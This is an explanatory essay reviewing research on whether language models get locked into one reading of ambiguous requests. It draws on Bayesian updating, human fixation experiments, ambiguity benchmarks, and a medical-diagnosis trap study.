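# Can a language model detect that it is locked into one interpretation?

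## What it means to be locked into an interpretation

Large language models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants, regularly receive requests that can be read in more than one way. A model is locked in when it settles on one reading and then gives contrary evidence much less weight than it deserves. This can start with a small ambiguity. Suppose someone types "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas" into an assistant that translates plain English into SQL, the language of database queries. The price might apply to both kinds of business, or only to the wellness programs. Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026) work through this request in *Probing Ambiguity*. The first model call in their system applied the price to both, and the resulting query returned two businesses. The other reading gives six. A user who wanted every day spa, whatever it cost, would get a list with four of them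 missing and no sign that the software had chosen between readings. Yin and colleagues note that the usual system writes only one query per question. They built theirs to look for the second reading and present both to the user.

So far this is only a wrong guess. It becomes lock-in if the user's next remarks point to the other reading and the assistant keeps filtering the spas by price. The same thing can happen on a larger scale, as when a first diagnosis affects how every later test result in a clinical case is interpreted. A model can also get locked into a wrong reading of its own surroundings, like the models that mistook the real internet for a simulation in 2026. A frame is a reading of the whole situation, such as "this is a test", that gives later details their meaning.

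### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then samples, which means it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. If it draws "all", it adds that word to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, and now "the" has a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end of the response.

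The model's own earlier words are therefore part of the input for its later ones. Once an answer has opened with "Here are the programs and spas at $150", the next sentences are more likely to fit that reading than to contradict it. Yet the opening contains no new information about what the user meant, because the model produced it. The model can still raise another reading by writing "or perhaps the price applies only to the programs", and the text after that will build on the doubt instead.

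Current models usually write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer or act. They can use it to consider a second interpretation, but Saparina and Lapata (2025) point out in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* that a reasoning model can also spend thousands of tokens on the wrong interpretation, reinforcing the original error as it goes.

Training adjusts a language model's weights, which then stay fixed while the model answers. The activations are the values the network computes as it processes a particular text, and they change with every token. An interpretation formed during a conversation is held in the text and the activations, so a fresh instance, a new copy of the model that has not seen the conversation, starts without it. But every fresh instance has the preferences that training put into the weights, so starting over does not remove lock-in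 caused by those preferences.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in large amounts of text. They later add reinforcement learning (RL), which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high score. The score may reflect which of two responses people preferred, or whether the answer to a maths problem was correct. Neither kind of score automatically rewards asking the user a clarifying question. A person who hears "Can you hand me the box?" in a room with two boxes will normally ask which one, but Jurafsky and Martin cite work showing that language models tend to avoid such questions and make wrong assumptions instead. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) attribute this to the rewards, arguing that if raters prefer direct answers, training makes models more likely to give them. This is plausible, though their experiments compare finished models and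 do not vary the reward.

### Ambiguity and vagueness

A request can be unclear without having several distinct readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) contrasts the word "bat", which has distinct meanings, with "is bald", which has one meaning with an unclear boundary. Borderline cases, such as a person who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, are the usual sign of vagueness. In *Ambiguity and vagueness*, the linguist Kennedy also treats the two as different kinds of uncertainty, although people often discuss them together.

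A single word can be both ambiguous and vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "harmful", which may mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. Even when it means emotional harm, the word is still vague, because it is unclear how much distress counts as harm. Generality differs from both. "I am going to visit one of my sisters" leaves open which sister, but "sister" doesn't have a separate meaning for each of them.

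The useful cases for studying lock-in are those with distinct readings, because later evidence can show which reading was meant. Something the user says next may show that the price was for the wellness programs alone. It is much less clear what would show that a model had the wrong boundary for "tall", since there may be no exact boundary. Benchmarks do not always make this distinction. For simplicity, Saparina and Lapata (2024) count vagueness as a type of ambiguity in *AMBROSIA*, the collection of database questions that includes the spa request. One of their vague questions is about who issued a financial product, where the answer might be a bank, a branch or both. A philosopher might call that generality, but each answer corresponds to a different database query, so evidence can still favour one over another.

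A clinical description such as "fever and a stiff neck" has a clear meaning, but several illnesses could explain it. "Reading" covers these possible explanations as well as the possible meanings of an ambiguous sentence, because in both cases several accounts fit the information received so far and more is still to come.

### Three conditions, and a calculation

A system is locked into an interpretation when three things are true together:

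- the evidence leaves more than one reading open;
- the system acts on one of them;
- contrary evidence moves it much less than it should.

The second condition is no fault by itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick one reading to be of any use, and an assistant that queried every request with two possible parses would be unbearable. The trouble is in the third condition, and "less than it should" needs a standard. Bayes' rule supplies one. In its odds form it takes a single multiplication:

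new odds on A = old odds on A × (probability of the evidence if A is right ÷ probability of the evidence if B is right)

Let A be the reading on which the price covers both kinds of business, and B the reading on which it covers only the wellness programs. Suppose the odds on A start at 4:1, a belief of 80%. The user then says that the list looks short, mentions that the spa visit is a present so the price doesn't matter, and asks the assistant to sort the spas by price, which would be pointless if they all cost $150. If each remark is three times as likely from someone who meant B, the odds on A should fall to 4:3, then 4:9, then 4:27, and belief in A should end at 4/31, about 13%.

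| How the reader treats each remark | Start | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 for B, as it deserves | 80% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 1.5:1 for B | 80% | 73% | 64% | 54% |
| Neutral | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1.2:1 for A | 80% | 83% | 85% | 87% |

A reader who treats each remark as neutral keeps an 80% belief in A. The bottom row is stranger and more worrying, because three pieces of evidence against A raise the reader's belief in it to 87%. This reader pays attention to every remark but interprets each one by assuming A is true. They take the short list as evidence that the filter works, and the wish to sort by price as evidence that price matters to this user.

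The second row illustrates that lock-in is a vague term. Someone who ends at 54% has given the evidence too little weight but has still moved a long way, and there is no exact point at which updating too little becomes lock-in. The calculation also assumes that the remarks are independent given either reading. If the second and third merely repeated the first, they would add no evidence, and a reader who stopped at 57% would be right.

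Several harmless conditions, such as justified confidence, can look like lock-in from the outside. If the user had written "only places that cost exactly $150", the request would rule out B, and the model would be right to stick to A despite some odd remarks.

Another is a strong prior, or high confidence before the evidence arrives. A reader who starts at 1000:1 for A and gives the three remarks their full weight ends at 1000:27, still about 97% sure of A. That is higher than the locked-in reader's 87%, but this reader's odds have fallen by a factor of 27, and four more remarks of the same strength would make B more likely. We can therefore tell whether a system is locked in by how far its belief moved, but not by its final belief alone. The starting odds may be unreasonable, but that is a different fault. Saparina and Lapata's 2024 tests suggest how lopsided a model's starting preference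 can be. They included questions built like the spa request. Among those for which Meta's Llama 3-70B produced at least one correct query, the model applied the modifier to both nouns more than 97% of the time. Nothing in the test later contradicted that choice, so the result shows a strong default but not how the model would have responded to correction.

The last condition that resembles being locked in is never having thought of interpretation B. In Bayesian terms, the reader gives B a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. This is hard to tell from stubbornness from the outside, but the remedy differs because mentioning B may be enough. If the reader's belief then shifts as far as the evidence warrants, the reader was weighing evidence correctly and lacked only the alternative.

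A model may have a reading available and not use it. Su and Cardie tested ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 1,000 questions, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged roughly 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions, the models typically answered directly more than 95% of the time, and even those most ready to ask for clarification did so in only about 5% of cases. The 60 to 80% figure somewhat overstates the models' ability to detect ambiguity, since many of them also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous. Flagging a question as ambiguous is also easier than stating its other meaning. Still, a direct answer is poor evidence that the model had no other reading available.

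### Why one example is not enough

In the spa case, the strength of the evidence was given. In real cases nobody knows it exactly, and a model that grows surer of its first view may simply have seen good evidence for it. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by analyzing many cases together. It uses the martingale property of rational belief, which is that the average of a reasoner's possible future beliefs should equal its present belief. If a reasoner could predict that its belief would go up, it should already have raised it.

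For example, a reader might be 80% sure of interpretation A over B and about to receive a clue that points to the right one three times out of four. The clue will favour A with probability 0.65, raising the reader's belief in A to about 92%, and B with probability 0.35, lowering it to about 57%. These average to 80%, where the reader began, so the rise to 92% is not a sign of bias. A biased reader, who treats every clue for B as slight support for A, might rise to 92% after a clue for A and 83% after a clue for B, which averages about 89%. Over many cases, such a reader's beliefs drift towards whatever they already favoured. He et al. call this drift belief entrenchment.

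The study measured entrenchment by having a separate judge model score, from 0 to 1, the belief expressed at the beginning and end of a piece of reasoning. It then fitted a straight line that used the starting belief to predict the change in belief. For a rational reasoner the slope should be zero, and a positive slope means that high beliefs tend to go higher and low ones lower. The tests covered forecasting questions, disputes from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. Entrenchment was widespread across models, subjects and system prompts.

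The slope can have causes other than lock-in, however. A model whose first estimate is too timid will also move further in the same direction as it reasons, even if it handles every piece of evidence well. So will a model that merely words its conclusions more firmly than its openings. He and colleagues found evidence against these more benign explanations. Greater entrenchment went with less accurate forecasts, whereas overcoming timidity should make forecasts more accurate. Their result makes lock-in credible as a general tendency, but it cannot show that any particular answer is a case of it.

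### People do this too

The psychologist Abraham Luchins gave a classic demonstration in 1942. His subjects had to measure out a quantity of water using three jars. In one practice problem, the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units and the target was 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. After several problems that the same method solved, subjects were given jars of 15, 39 and 3 units and a target of 18. The method still works, since 39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18, but it is quicker to add 15 and 3. Most people who had done the practice problems used the long method, while nearly everyone who had not done them found the short one.

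Strictly, that is habit and not yet lock-in, because the long method still gives a correct answer. A later problem came closer to lock-in because the long method fails on it. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the long method gives 42 and only 28 − 3 works, yet many subjects could not solve it. Luchins called the effect *Einstellung*, German for a set or attitude. The psychologists Crooks and McNeil later varied the number of practice problems from none to forty and found that flexibility fell steadily as practice increased.

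Anchoring occurs without any practice. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

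Another of their experiments is closer to what happens in a language model, because the subjects produced the anchor themselves. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted their estimate far too little. A model that conditions on its own opening sentences is in a similar position, though the cause may be different.

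Luchins also tried a warning. When he told subjects "Don't be blind", over half of them switched to the simplest solution on the remaining problems. They had been able to find it all along, and had apparently not noticed that they needed to look. Evidence about language models has to separate the same things, and it comes down to three questions:

- Can the model produce another reading when someone asks for one?
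- Does it revise its first reading, by about the right amount, when the evidence turns?
- When it fails to revise, does it notice?

The last of these is the hardest to test. A model may correct itself without assessing its own processing, because the new evidence was strong. It may also write that it could be stuck on one interpretation, and then continue as before.

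## Can models name more than one reading?

The simplest test is to show a model an ambiguous sentence and ask what it can mean. Grading the answers is harder, because nobody has a complete list of a sentence's meanings. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by pairing each sentence with a second one. The reader decides whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open, and an ambiguity counts only if it changes that verdict. Their benchmark, AmbiEnt, has 1,645 pairs. About 35% are ambiguous, and each ambiguous pair comes with a rewritten version for every meaning.

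One item pairs "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" with "The cat was not hit by a car". If "I'm afraid" means "I'm worried", the speaker doesn't know what happened, and the second sentence might be true. If it means "I'm sorry to tell you", the second sentence is false. Nine people who had to choose a single verdict split seven to two. When rewritten versions made the meaning explicit, all nine agreed on the verdict for each.

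### Writing readings, recognising them and expecting them

Liu and colleagues first had models write the readings themselves, after telling each model that an ambiguity affected the verdict and giving it four solved examples. Human raters then checked 50 of each model's answers and accepted 32% of GPT-4's, the best result among six models. Similar raters accepted about 90% of the benchmark's own readings.

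Even 32% may be an overestimate. For the sentence "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", ChatGPT gave two meanings by adding either that he therefore does follow his dreams or that he therefore doesn't. Each addition forces one meaning, so raters could accept it. But neither identifies the source of the ambiguity, which is whether his mother advises him to follow his dreams or he follows them instead of taking her advice.

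A model might accept a reading that it cannot write itself. To test this, the researchers asked models to mark four statements about each reading true or false: the sentence may mean this, does not necessarily mean this, cannot mean this, and can only mean this. GPT-4 was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It marked all four statements correctly for only 2.5% of readings, which is worse than guessing. For 76% of the pairs of readings, GPT-4 agreed that the sentence might mean either one, but also that it could *only* mean the first and could *only* mean the second. A general tendency to agree would produce this pattern, so a model's "yes, it could mean that" is weak evidence that it recognizes the reading.

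The last test involves no questions at all. A model that allows for both meanings of a sentence should not find it surprising when the text goes on in a way that fits either. Liu and colleagues had each model write 100 continuations of an unambiguous rewrite, then measured how much less likely those continuations became after the ambiguous original:

average of [ log P(continuation | rewrite) − log P(continuation | original) ]

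A result near zero means that the original sentence leads the model to expect this meaning about as strongly as the explicit version does. For comparison, the researchers ran the same test on a sentence with one noun swapped, such as "library" for "school". A model passed an item if the original fitted every true reading better than it fitted the altered sentence. FLAN-T5, the smallest model in the study, passed 81% of items, against 33% for chance, although raters had accepted none of the readings it wrote. The comparison is easy because the altered sentence is about something else, but the result suggests that a model's probabilities can allow for a reading that the model fails to state.

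### Logic and databases

People can disagree about whether two English paraphrases express different readings, but translating the sentence into a formal language settles the question. In *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*, Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023) had models turn sentences such as "The man saw the boy with the telescope" into logical formulas. In one correct formula, the boy has the telescope, and in the other, the man looks through it. The prompt showed models how to translate "the boy with the telescope" and "saw with the telescope", but it included no sentence that allowed both readings.

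The researchers then checked whether both formulas appeared among a model's five most probable outputs. They tested seven models on five types of ambiguity, with 200 sentences of each type. In 28 of the 35 combinations of model and ambiguity type, no sentence produced both formulas. The highest rate was 15%, on sentences like "the man drank and ate or swam". The five outputs were usually variants of the same reading. GPT-3.5 wrote one formula for the telescope sentences almost perfectly and never gave the other.

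Yet a model that gave only one reading under an ordinary prompt could write the formula for either. In a second experiment, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues put ten worked examples before each sentence and varied how many used each reading. For instance, "every cow saw a dog" can mean that the cows all saw the same dog or that they may have seen different ones. On sentences of this type, the mix of readings in a fairly small model's outputs matched the mix in the examples almost exactly.

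A task can be ambiguous even when the sentence is clear. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduces AmbiBench, a set of six ambiguous labelling tasks. If "The duck is in the canyon" has the label X, X could stand for animals or for outdoor places. With one example of each label and no description of the task, most people and models could only guess. As the number of labelled sentences grew to twenty, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 worked out the intended task better than the human participants did. It still fell well short of an ideal reasoner, which guesses until the examples rule out one task and then makes no mistakes. This is evidence that a model can adopt whichever reading the examples favour. AmbiBench doesn't test the harder task of naming both readings while the examples still fit both.

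Saparina and Lapata tested whether models can name more than one reading with AMBROSIA, a set of 1,277 ambiguous questions about 846 databases. For example, "What activities does each gym offer?" could mean a separate list for each gym or only the activities that all the gyms share. The researchers told the models that a question might be ambiguous and asked for one database query per interpretation. Llama 3-70B, the best performer, found every reading for 1.9% of the questions, and GPT-4o did so for 0.4%. Adding a worked example raised these figures to 3.7% and 4.5%.

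Difficulty with SQL explains some of these failures, but not those on questions like the gym one. When a question of that type spelled out a single reading, Llama 3-70B wrote the correct query 90% of the time. Each question has two readings, so the model must have been able to write both queries for at least 80% of the questions, but it gave both for only 2.9% when the wording was ambiguous.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

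Newer models do better, though they still miss many readings, partly because they have trouble telling ambiguous cases from clear ones. In *Correct-Detect*, Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B whom a pronoun refers to. In "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon", "she" could be either woman. When the sentence contained clues that made one reading clearly more likely, GPT-4o was about as accurate as people (80% against 77%, if "probably Amanda" counts as choosing Amanda). Without those clues, people answered "mostly ambiguous" much more often, but GPT-4o did so only slightly more often. Shore and colleagues could get the models to perform well at resolving pronouns or at flagging ambiguous ones, but not at both together.

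In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) had models list the readings of a question, merge the duplicates and estimate how likely each one was. They rated a question as more ambiguous when the probability was spread more evenly across its readings. They scored the method by how often it ranked a random ambiguous question above a random clear one, so guessing would score 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72% on AmbigQA, a standard set of factual questions, and 62% on AMBROSIA. When the researchers instead asked it directly how ambiguous each question was, it scored 67% and 58%, so listing the readings helped only a little.

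Some of the apparent errors are due to mistakes in the benchmark. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) checked AmbigQA by hand for *What Is a Clarification?* and found mislabelled questions. For example, "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" is labelled "ambiguous", but it simply has two parts. They compiled 100 questions with corrected answers and tested GPT-5.5 on these and on 96 requests from AMBROSIA. The table gives the share of readings each method found and the share of its outputs that were correct.

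| Method | Factual questions: found | Factual questions: correct | Database requests: found | Database requests: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once for every plausible answer | 69% | 79% | 56% | 65% |
| Ask for a single answer, fifty times | 58% | 84% | 49% | 59% |
| Rewrite the question for each reading, then answer each version | 85% | 79% | 62% | 47% |

The "found" columns count only readings that GPT-5.5 could answer reliably once they were spelled out, so a miss doesn't mean the model lacked the knowledge to answer. Fifty separate attempts found fewer readings than a single request for all of them, because repeated sampling tends to produce the same readings. Rewriting the question first found the most readings, but more than half of its output on database requests was wrong. This method also had an advantage because Tang and colleagues tuned its cut-off separately for each model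 and dataset.

These figures suggest a large improvement on the 2024 results, but the studies are not directly comparable. Tang and colleagues left out readings that the model could not answer, and their strictest measure penalises extra readings as well as missing ones. By that measure, a single request to GPT-5.5 produced exactly the right set of readings for 35% of the factual questions and 11% of the database requests.

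Models also find some kinds of ambiguity more easily than others. Su and Cardie compared the reasons that models and people gave for calling a question ambiguous. Models too often cited several people or things sharing a name. They seldom cited scope, which people often did. For example, the answer to "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be a continent or a single battlefield. More reasoning may not fix this. In preliminary experiments for their 2025 paper, Saparina and Lapata found that reasoning models handled ambiguity no better than ordinary ones and cost much more to run.

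### Valid answers and available answers

Tang and colleagues argue that whether a question counts as ambiguous should depend on the model as well as the question. For example, the answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model whose training covered only the 2016 film can give only Johansson's name, so the question would not count as ambiguous for that model.

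They define two sets. For a question x, let p\*(y | x) be the true distribution over correct answers, and p(y | x) the probability that a particular model gives answer y. Then:

W(x) = { y : p\*(y | x) > 0 }

M(x) = { y in W(x) : p(y | x) > 0 }

W(x) contains every answer that is valid in the world, and M(x) contains those that this model can produce. The size of W(x) is the question's world ambiguity, and the size of M(x) is its model ambiguity. In the example, W(x) has two members, but M(x) has one for a model that knows only the 2016 film. A language model gives every string at least a tiny probability, so "> 0" here means a probability large enough to matter. For factual questions, the researchers sampled ten answers to a rewritten question for each reading and counted the reading as available if at least nine agreed with the reference answer.

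Larger models produced more of the valid answers. In larger models, the number of answers available to the model, |M(x)|, also followed the number that existed, |W(x)|, more closely. Even the strongest model fell well short of the full set.

Outside a benchmark, nobody supplies the list of rewritten questions, so Tang and colleagues also propose a way to estimate M(x) from the model alone. It relies on clarifications, which are versions of the question that settle what it means. A valid clarification must have exactly one answer, and that answer must also be valid for the original question. Clarifications with the same answer belong to the same group, so each group has its own answer. If every valid answer has at least one clarification, the groups and the valid answers match one to one.

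The method, CircleClar, uses this match as a check:

1. Ask the model six times for every plausible answer, and pool the results.
2. For each answer, have the model write a clarified question that should lead to it.
3. Have the model answer the clarified question ten times.
4. Keep the answer if it comes back more often than any other, and at least six times.

"Scarlett Johansson" should lead to a question about the 2016 film, and that question should lead back to her. An invented answer is less likely to pass this check. The check removed many wrong answers and few right ones, and CircleClar had the best overall accuracy in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. But the check cannot recover a reading that the model did not propose in step 1, and it misses errors that the model repeats consistently.

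Tang and colleagues then derive a rule for responding. A model should abstain if M(x) is empty, answer if it has one member, and ask the user if it has more. The rule is doubtful when M(x) has one member. A model that knows only the 2016 cast would answer "Scarlett Johansson", and someone asking about the 1967 film would get a wrong answer with no warning. The model may know that there is an older film but not know the actor's name. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that M(x) leaves out readings that a model recognises but cannot answer.

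Counting answers also merges readings that share an answer. Nahum and colleagues give the example of the world's tallest building, which may be the same building whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. The difference appears only when the user asks a follow-up question, such as how tall it is. The size of M(x) is therefore a minimum for the number of readings available to a model.

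### Blindness and lock-in

A model that has no access to a second reading is blind to it. This differs from lock-in because there is no other reading for contrary evidence to support. If the user adds "I mean the old cartoon", a model with no information about the 1967 film cannot use the remark. Telling the model to consider other readings will not help, and neither will starting a fresh instance, because every copy has the same gap. The model needs outside information, such as a web search, a reference document or the output of a model with more information on the subject.

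Most of the failures described above are milder than this. Llama 3-70B could write both gym queries, and GPT-5.5 could answer the readings it missed, but neither model raised the missing readings unless something prompted it to. Mentioning the other reading may be enough in these cases.

An experiment on lock-in should therefore begin by stating the second reading and checking that the model can work with it. Otherwise, the experimenters may conclude that the model is locked into the first reading when it actually lacks the knowledge needed for the second. This risk is greatest when the readings depend on specialist facts, as when a patient has an illness that was not in the model's training data. It is smaller for sentences like the gym question, where the second reading requires only a knowledge of English.

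### When one reading is enough

A fair objection to naming several readings is that the most likely one is usually right, and users don't want a list of everything they might have meant. A model asked whose face is on the ten-dollar bill could mention Canadian and Australian dollars, but an American answer will suit most people. People take the same shortcut. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), which compares humans with language models in task-based conversations, reports that people rarely asked about ambiguous wording. They acted on a presumed meaning and sometimes had to sort out the confusion later.

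Telling a model to ask about every ambiguity can reduce wrong assumptions but lead to needless questions. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) paired models with a simulated user who had one reading in mind and corrected wrong guesses. By default, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nearly always guessed first, and made roughly one wrong assumption per conversation. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to ask about any ambiguity, its wrong assumptions on AmbigQA fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But the conversations became more than twice as long, and the model asked an average of 1.8 questions that it had already asked or the user had already answered. The share of conversations with no wrong assumption and no needless question fell from 32% to 25%. A prompt that the researchers had refined using transcripts of such mistakes raised it to 39%.

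The 32% makes guessing look worse than it is in ordinary use. Dutta and colleagues turned 1,142 questions into 3,649 test cases, one for each possible reading. A model that always answered immediately with one valid reading could satisfy at most 31% of these simulated users, because the test gives rare readings the same weight as the obvious ones that real users usually mean.

Whether to guess depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the likeliest reading is right, L the cost of acting on the wrong one, and c the cost of asking. If asking settles the matter, it is worth doing when:

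(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose the model's guess about what the user meant has a 90% chance of being right. If a wrong guess causes as much trouble as three clarifying questions, the expected loss from guessing is 0.3 questions. That is less than the one question it would take to ask, so the model should answer. If a wrong guess is as bad as fifty questions, the expected loss is 5 and the model should ask.

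L depends heavily on whether the user can see the mistake. Anyone who meant the 1967 film can see from "Scarlett Johansson, in the 2016 film" that the answer is about the wrong film, and naming the film adds four words. A user can't tell from the list of spas that four are missing, and may use it to make a booking or a budget. L is higher still when a model acts on its reading by deleting files or sending messages, because a later correction may not undo the damage.

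When a request has two or three plausible readings and each has a short answer, giving all the answers can be quicker than asking which reading the user meant. Saparina and Lapata discuss the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", which has two readings that need different database queries. They pair each reading with its own query, so the user can pick one without another round of conversation. They expect at most five readings in such a list, and suggest that a clarifying question may be better when there are more.

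A model could also list readings in its chain of thought and still give a one-line answer, mentioning a second reading only when the choice matters. In the tests by Nahum and colleagues, listing the readings of a factual question and merging the duplicates took about 144 tokens, roughly a paragraph of text.

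## Do models revise a first reading when the evidence turns against it?

A model may be able to state another reading and still not switch to it when the evidence says it should. A wrong answer alone doesn't prove this, because the model may be unable to solve the problem. Researchers therefore use pairs of nearly identical cases, where the familiar answer is right for one but a small change makes it wrong for the other. If a model solves the unchanged case and then repeats its answer on the changed one, the mistake looks more like fixation than inability, because the model has shown that it can handle that kind of problem.

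### One line in a patient's history

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), named after Luchins's Einstellung effect, contains 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 illnesses. One pair describes a 22-year-old man with sudden stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low blood oxygen. He smokes and has a family history of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In the control case, he has had a pneumothorax himself, and the right diagnosis is that it has happened again. In the trap case, his history instead includes a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. The right diagnosis is now a pulmonary embolism, which occurs when such a clot breaks loose and blocks an artery in the lungs. The baseline model answered "pneumothorax" both times.

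The pairs come from DDXPlus, a large set of synthetic patient records. Chen and colleagues made them in four steps:

1. Keep only the records where DDXPlus gives the correct illness and its closest rival almost the same probability, within half a percentage point.
2. Have a language model rewrite each record as a patient's own account.
3. Find the detail that best separates the two illnesses and replace it with one typical of the rival.
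4. Keep the pair if at least two of three judge models agree that the new account makes the rival a plausible and likely diagnosis.

Four doctors then checked 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% of them valid.

The main measure is the trap rate:

trap rate = pairs where the model gives the control diagnosis both times ÷ pairs where it gets the control case right

The table shows the trap rate for several models, how often each got the trap case right, and how often it named a third illness. The last two figures are calculated from the published accuracies, and all three cover only the pairs where the model had solved the control case.

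| Model | Control case right | Then: trap case right | Then: same diagnosis again (trap rate) | Then: a third illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 29% | 43% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45% | 16% | 66% | 18% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact trap rate was 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 got the trap case right equally often, although Sonnet looks much more flexible by exact trap rate. Sonnet abandoned its original diagnosis more readily, but often replaced it with another wrong one.

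The control case is also a limited safeguard, because it shows that a model can recognise a pneumothorax but not that it knows what a past clot implies. GPT-5 surely knows this, but smaller models may not know the equivalent fact for every illness in the set. A model that couldn't tell the two illnesses apart and picked one at random would have a trap rate of 50%, close to GPT-5's.

### Are stronger models more susceptible?

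Chen and colleagues argue that a more capable model learns the usual patterns of illness so well that it overlooks the detail that breaks the pattern. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did have the best control scores of any model tested without extra machinery, and both had trap rates above 50%.

The rest of the results don't fit this claim well. In the Qwen3 family, the trap rate fell from 54% for the 14-billion-parameter model to 43% for the 32- and 235-billion-parameter models. Baichuan-M2-32B, a mid-sized medical model, had the highest rate. Chen and colleagues themselves report no meaningful correlation between size and trap rate. The measure may also be biased against models with good control scores, since it grades each model on a different set of pairs. A model that leans towards pneumothorax will get more of the pneumothorax controls right and fall into more of the matching traps.

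GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all date from 2025, so these results say little about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Could the repeated diagnosis be reasonable?

Pneumothorax might still be the best guess for the man with the clot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his age, smoking and family history make a pneumothorax four times as likely as an embolism, and that a past clot is ten times as common in people with an embolism as in people with a pneumothorax. The clot then changes the odds on pneumothorax from 4:1 to 4:10, and embolism becomes the better answer at 71%. But if the odds start at 20:1, they end at 20:10. Pneumothorax is then still 67% likely, so repeating the diagnosis would not be a mistake.

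The first step in building the pairs guards against this. If two illnesses start out almost equally likely, a detail that favours one of them should decide between them. But the starting probabilities come from DDXPlus, and a model trained on ordinary medical writing may have learned different ones, which could even be more accurate. The judge models checked only that the rival was plausible and likely, not that it had become *more* likely than the original illness.

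The doctors' approval makes it unlikely that base rates explain most of the failures, but we can't tell from the trap rate how many they do explain. Asking each model for a probability in both cases would show how much the clot changed its estimate.

### A remedy that checks the evidence

Chen and colleagues also built ECR-Agent, a system that makes Qwen3-32B go through the evidence before it decides. The model lists five candidate illnesses and separately records each fact about the patient as present, absent or not mentioned. It then searches medical databases for findings that would distinguish the candidates, and checks for findings that would be expected with each illness but that the patient lacks. A candidate gains points for matches and loses them for conflicts and gaps. The system can also consult notes from its practice on 853 training cases, where GPT-5 gave it up to three rounds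 of corrections.

ECR-Agent got 69% of the control cases right and had a trap rate of 34%, compared with 40% and 43% for Qwen3-32B alone. Most of this improvement came from better diagnosis in general. On the pairs where ECR-Agent solved the control case, it got the trap case right 35% of the time, compared with 29% for Qwen3-32B. Without the practice notes the figure was 36%, so the notes improved medical accuracy but not flexibility. MDAgent, an existing system in which several copies of a model debate the case, also reached 35%, though it solved far fewer controls.

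ECR-Agent reached the right answer on the chest-pain case, but its reasoning was doubtful. In its log, the agent counts the lack of a scan against pneumothorax, although no scan shows an embolism either. It also uses the past clot to rule out pneumothorax as the primary cause, although a past clot only makes an embolism more likely.

### When the prompt states the rule

Base rates don't justify keeping the usual interpretation when the prompt itself says how to interpret what the model sees. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) tests such a case with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The images show finished games of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi, and Dots and Boxes. Each board appears once with the usual rule and once with the opposite rule, under which, for example, three in a row loses or the player with fewer pieces wins. The prompt states the rule without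 naming the game, then asks who won or who lost.

Across 14 models, average accuracy was 67.1% under the usual rules and 52.5% under the opposite ones, where guessing would score 50%. Some models scored well below 50% under the opposite rules, which suggests that they were not merely confused. Molmo2-4B, a small open model, was right only 22% of the time on Reversi with the opposite rule, so it must mostly have given the answers that are correct under the usual rule.

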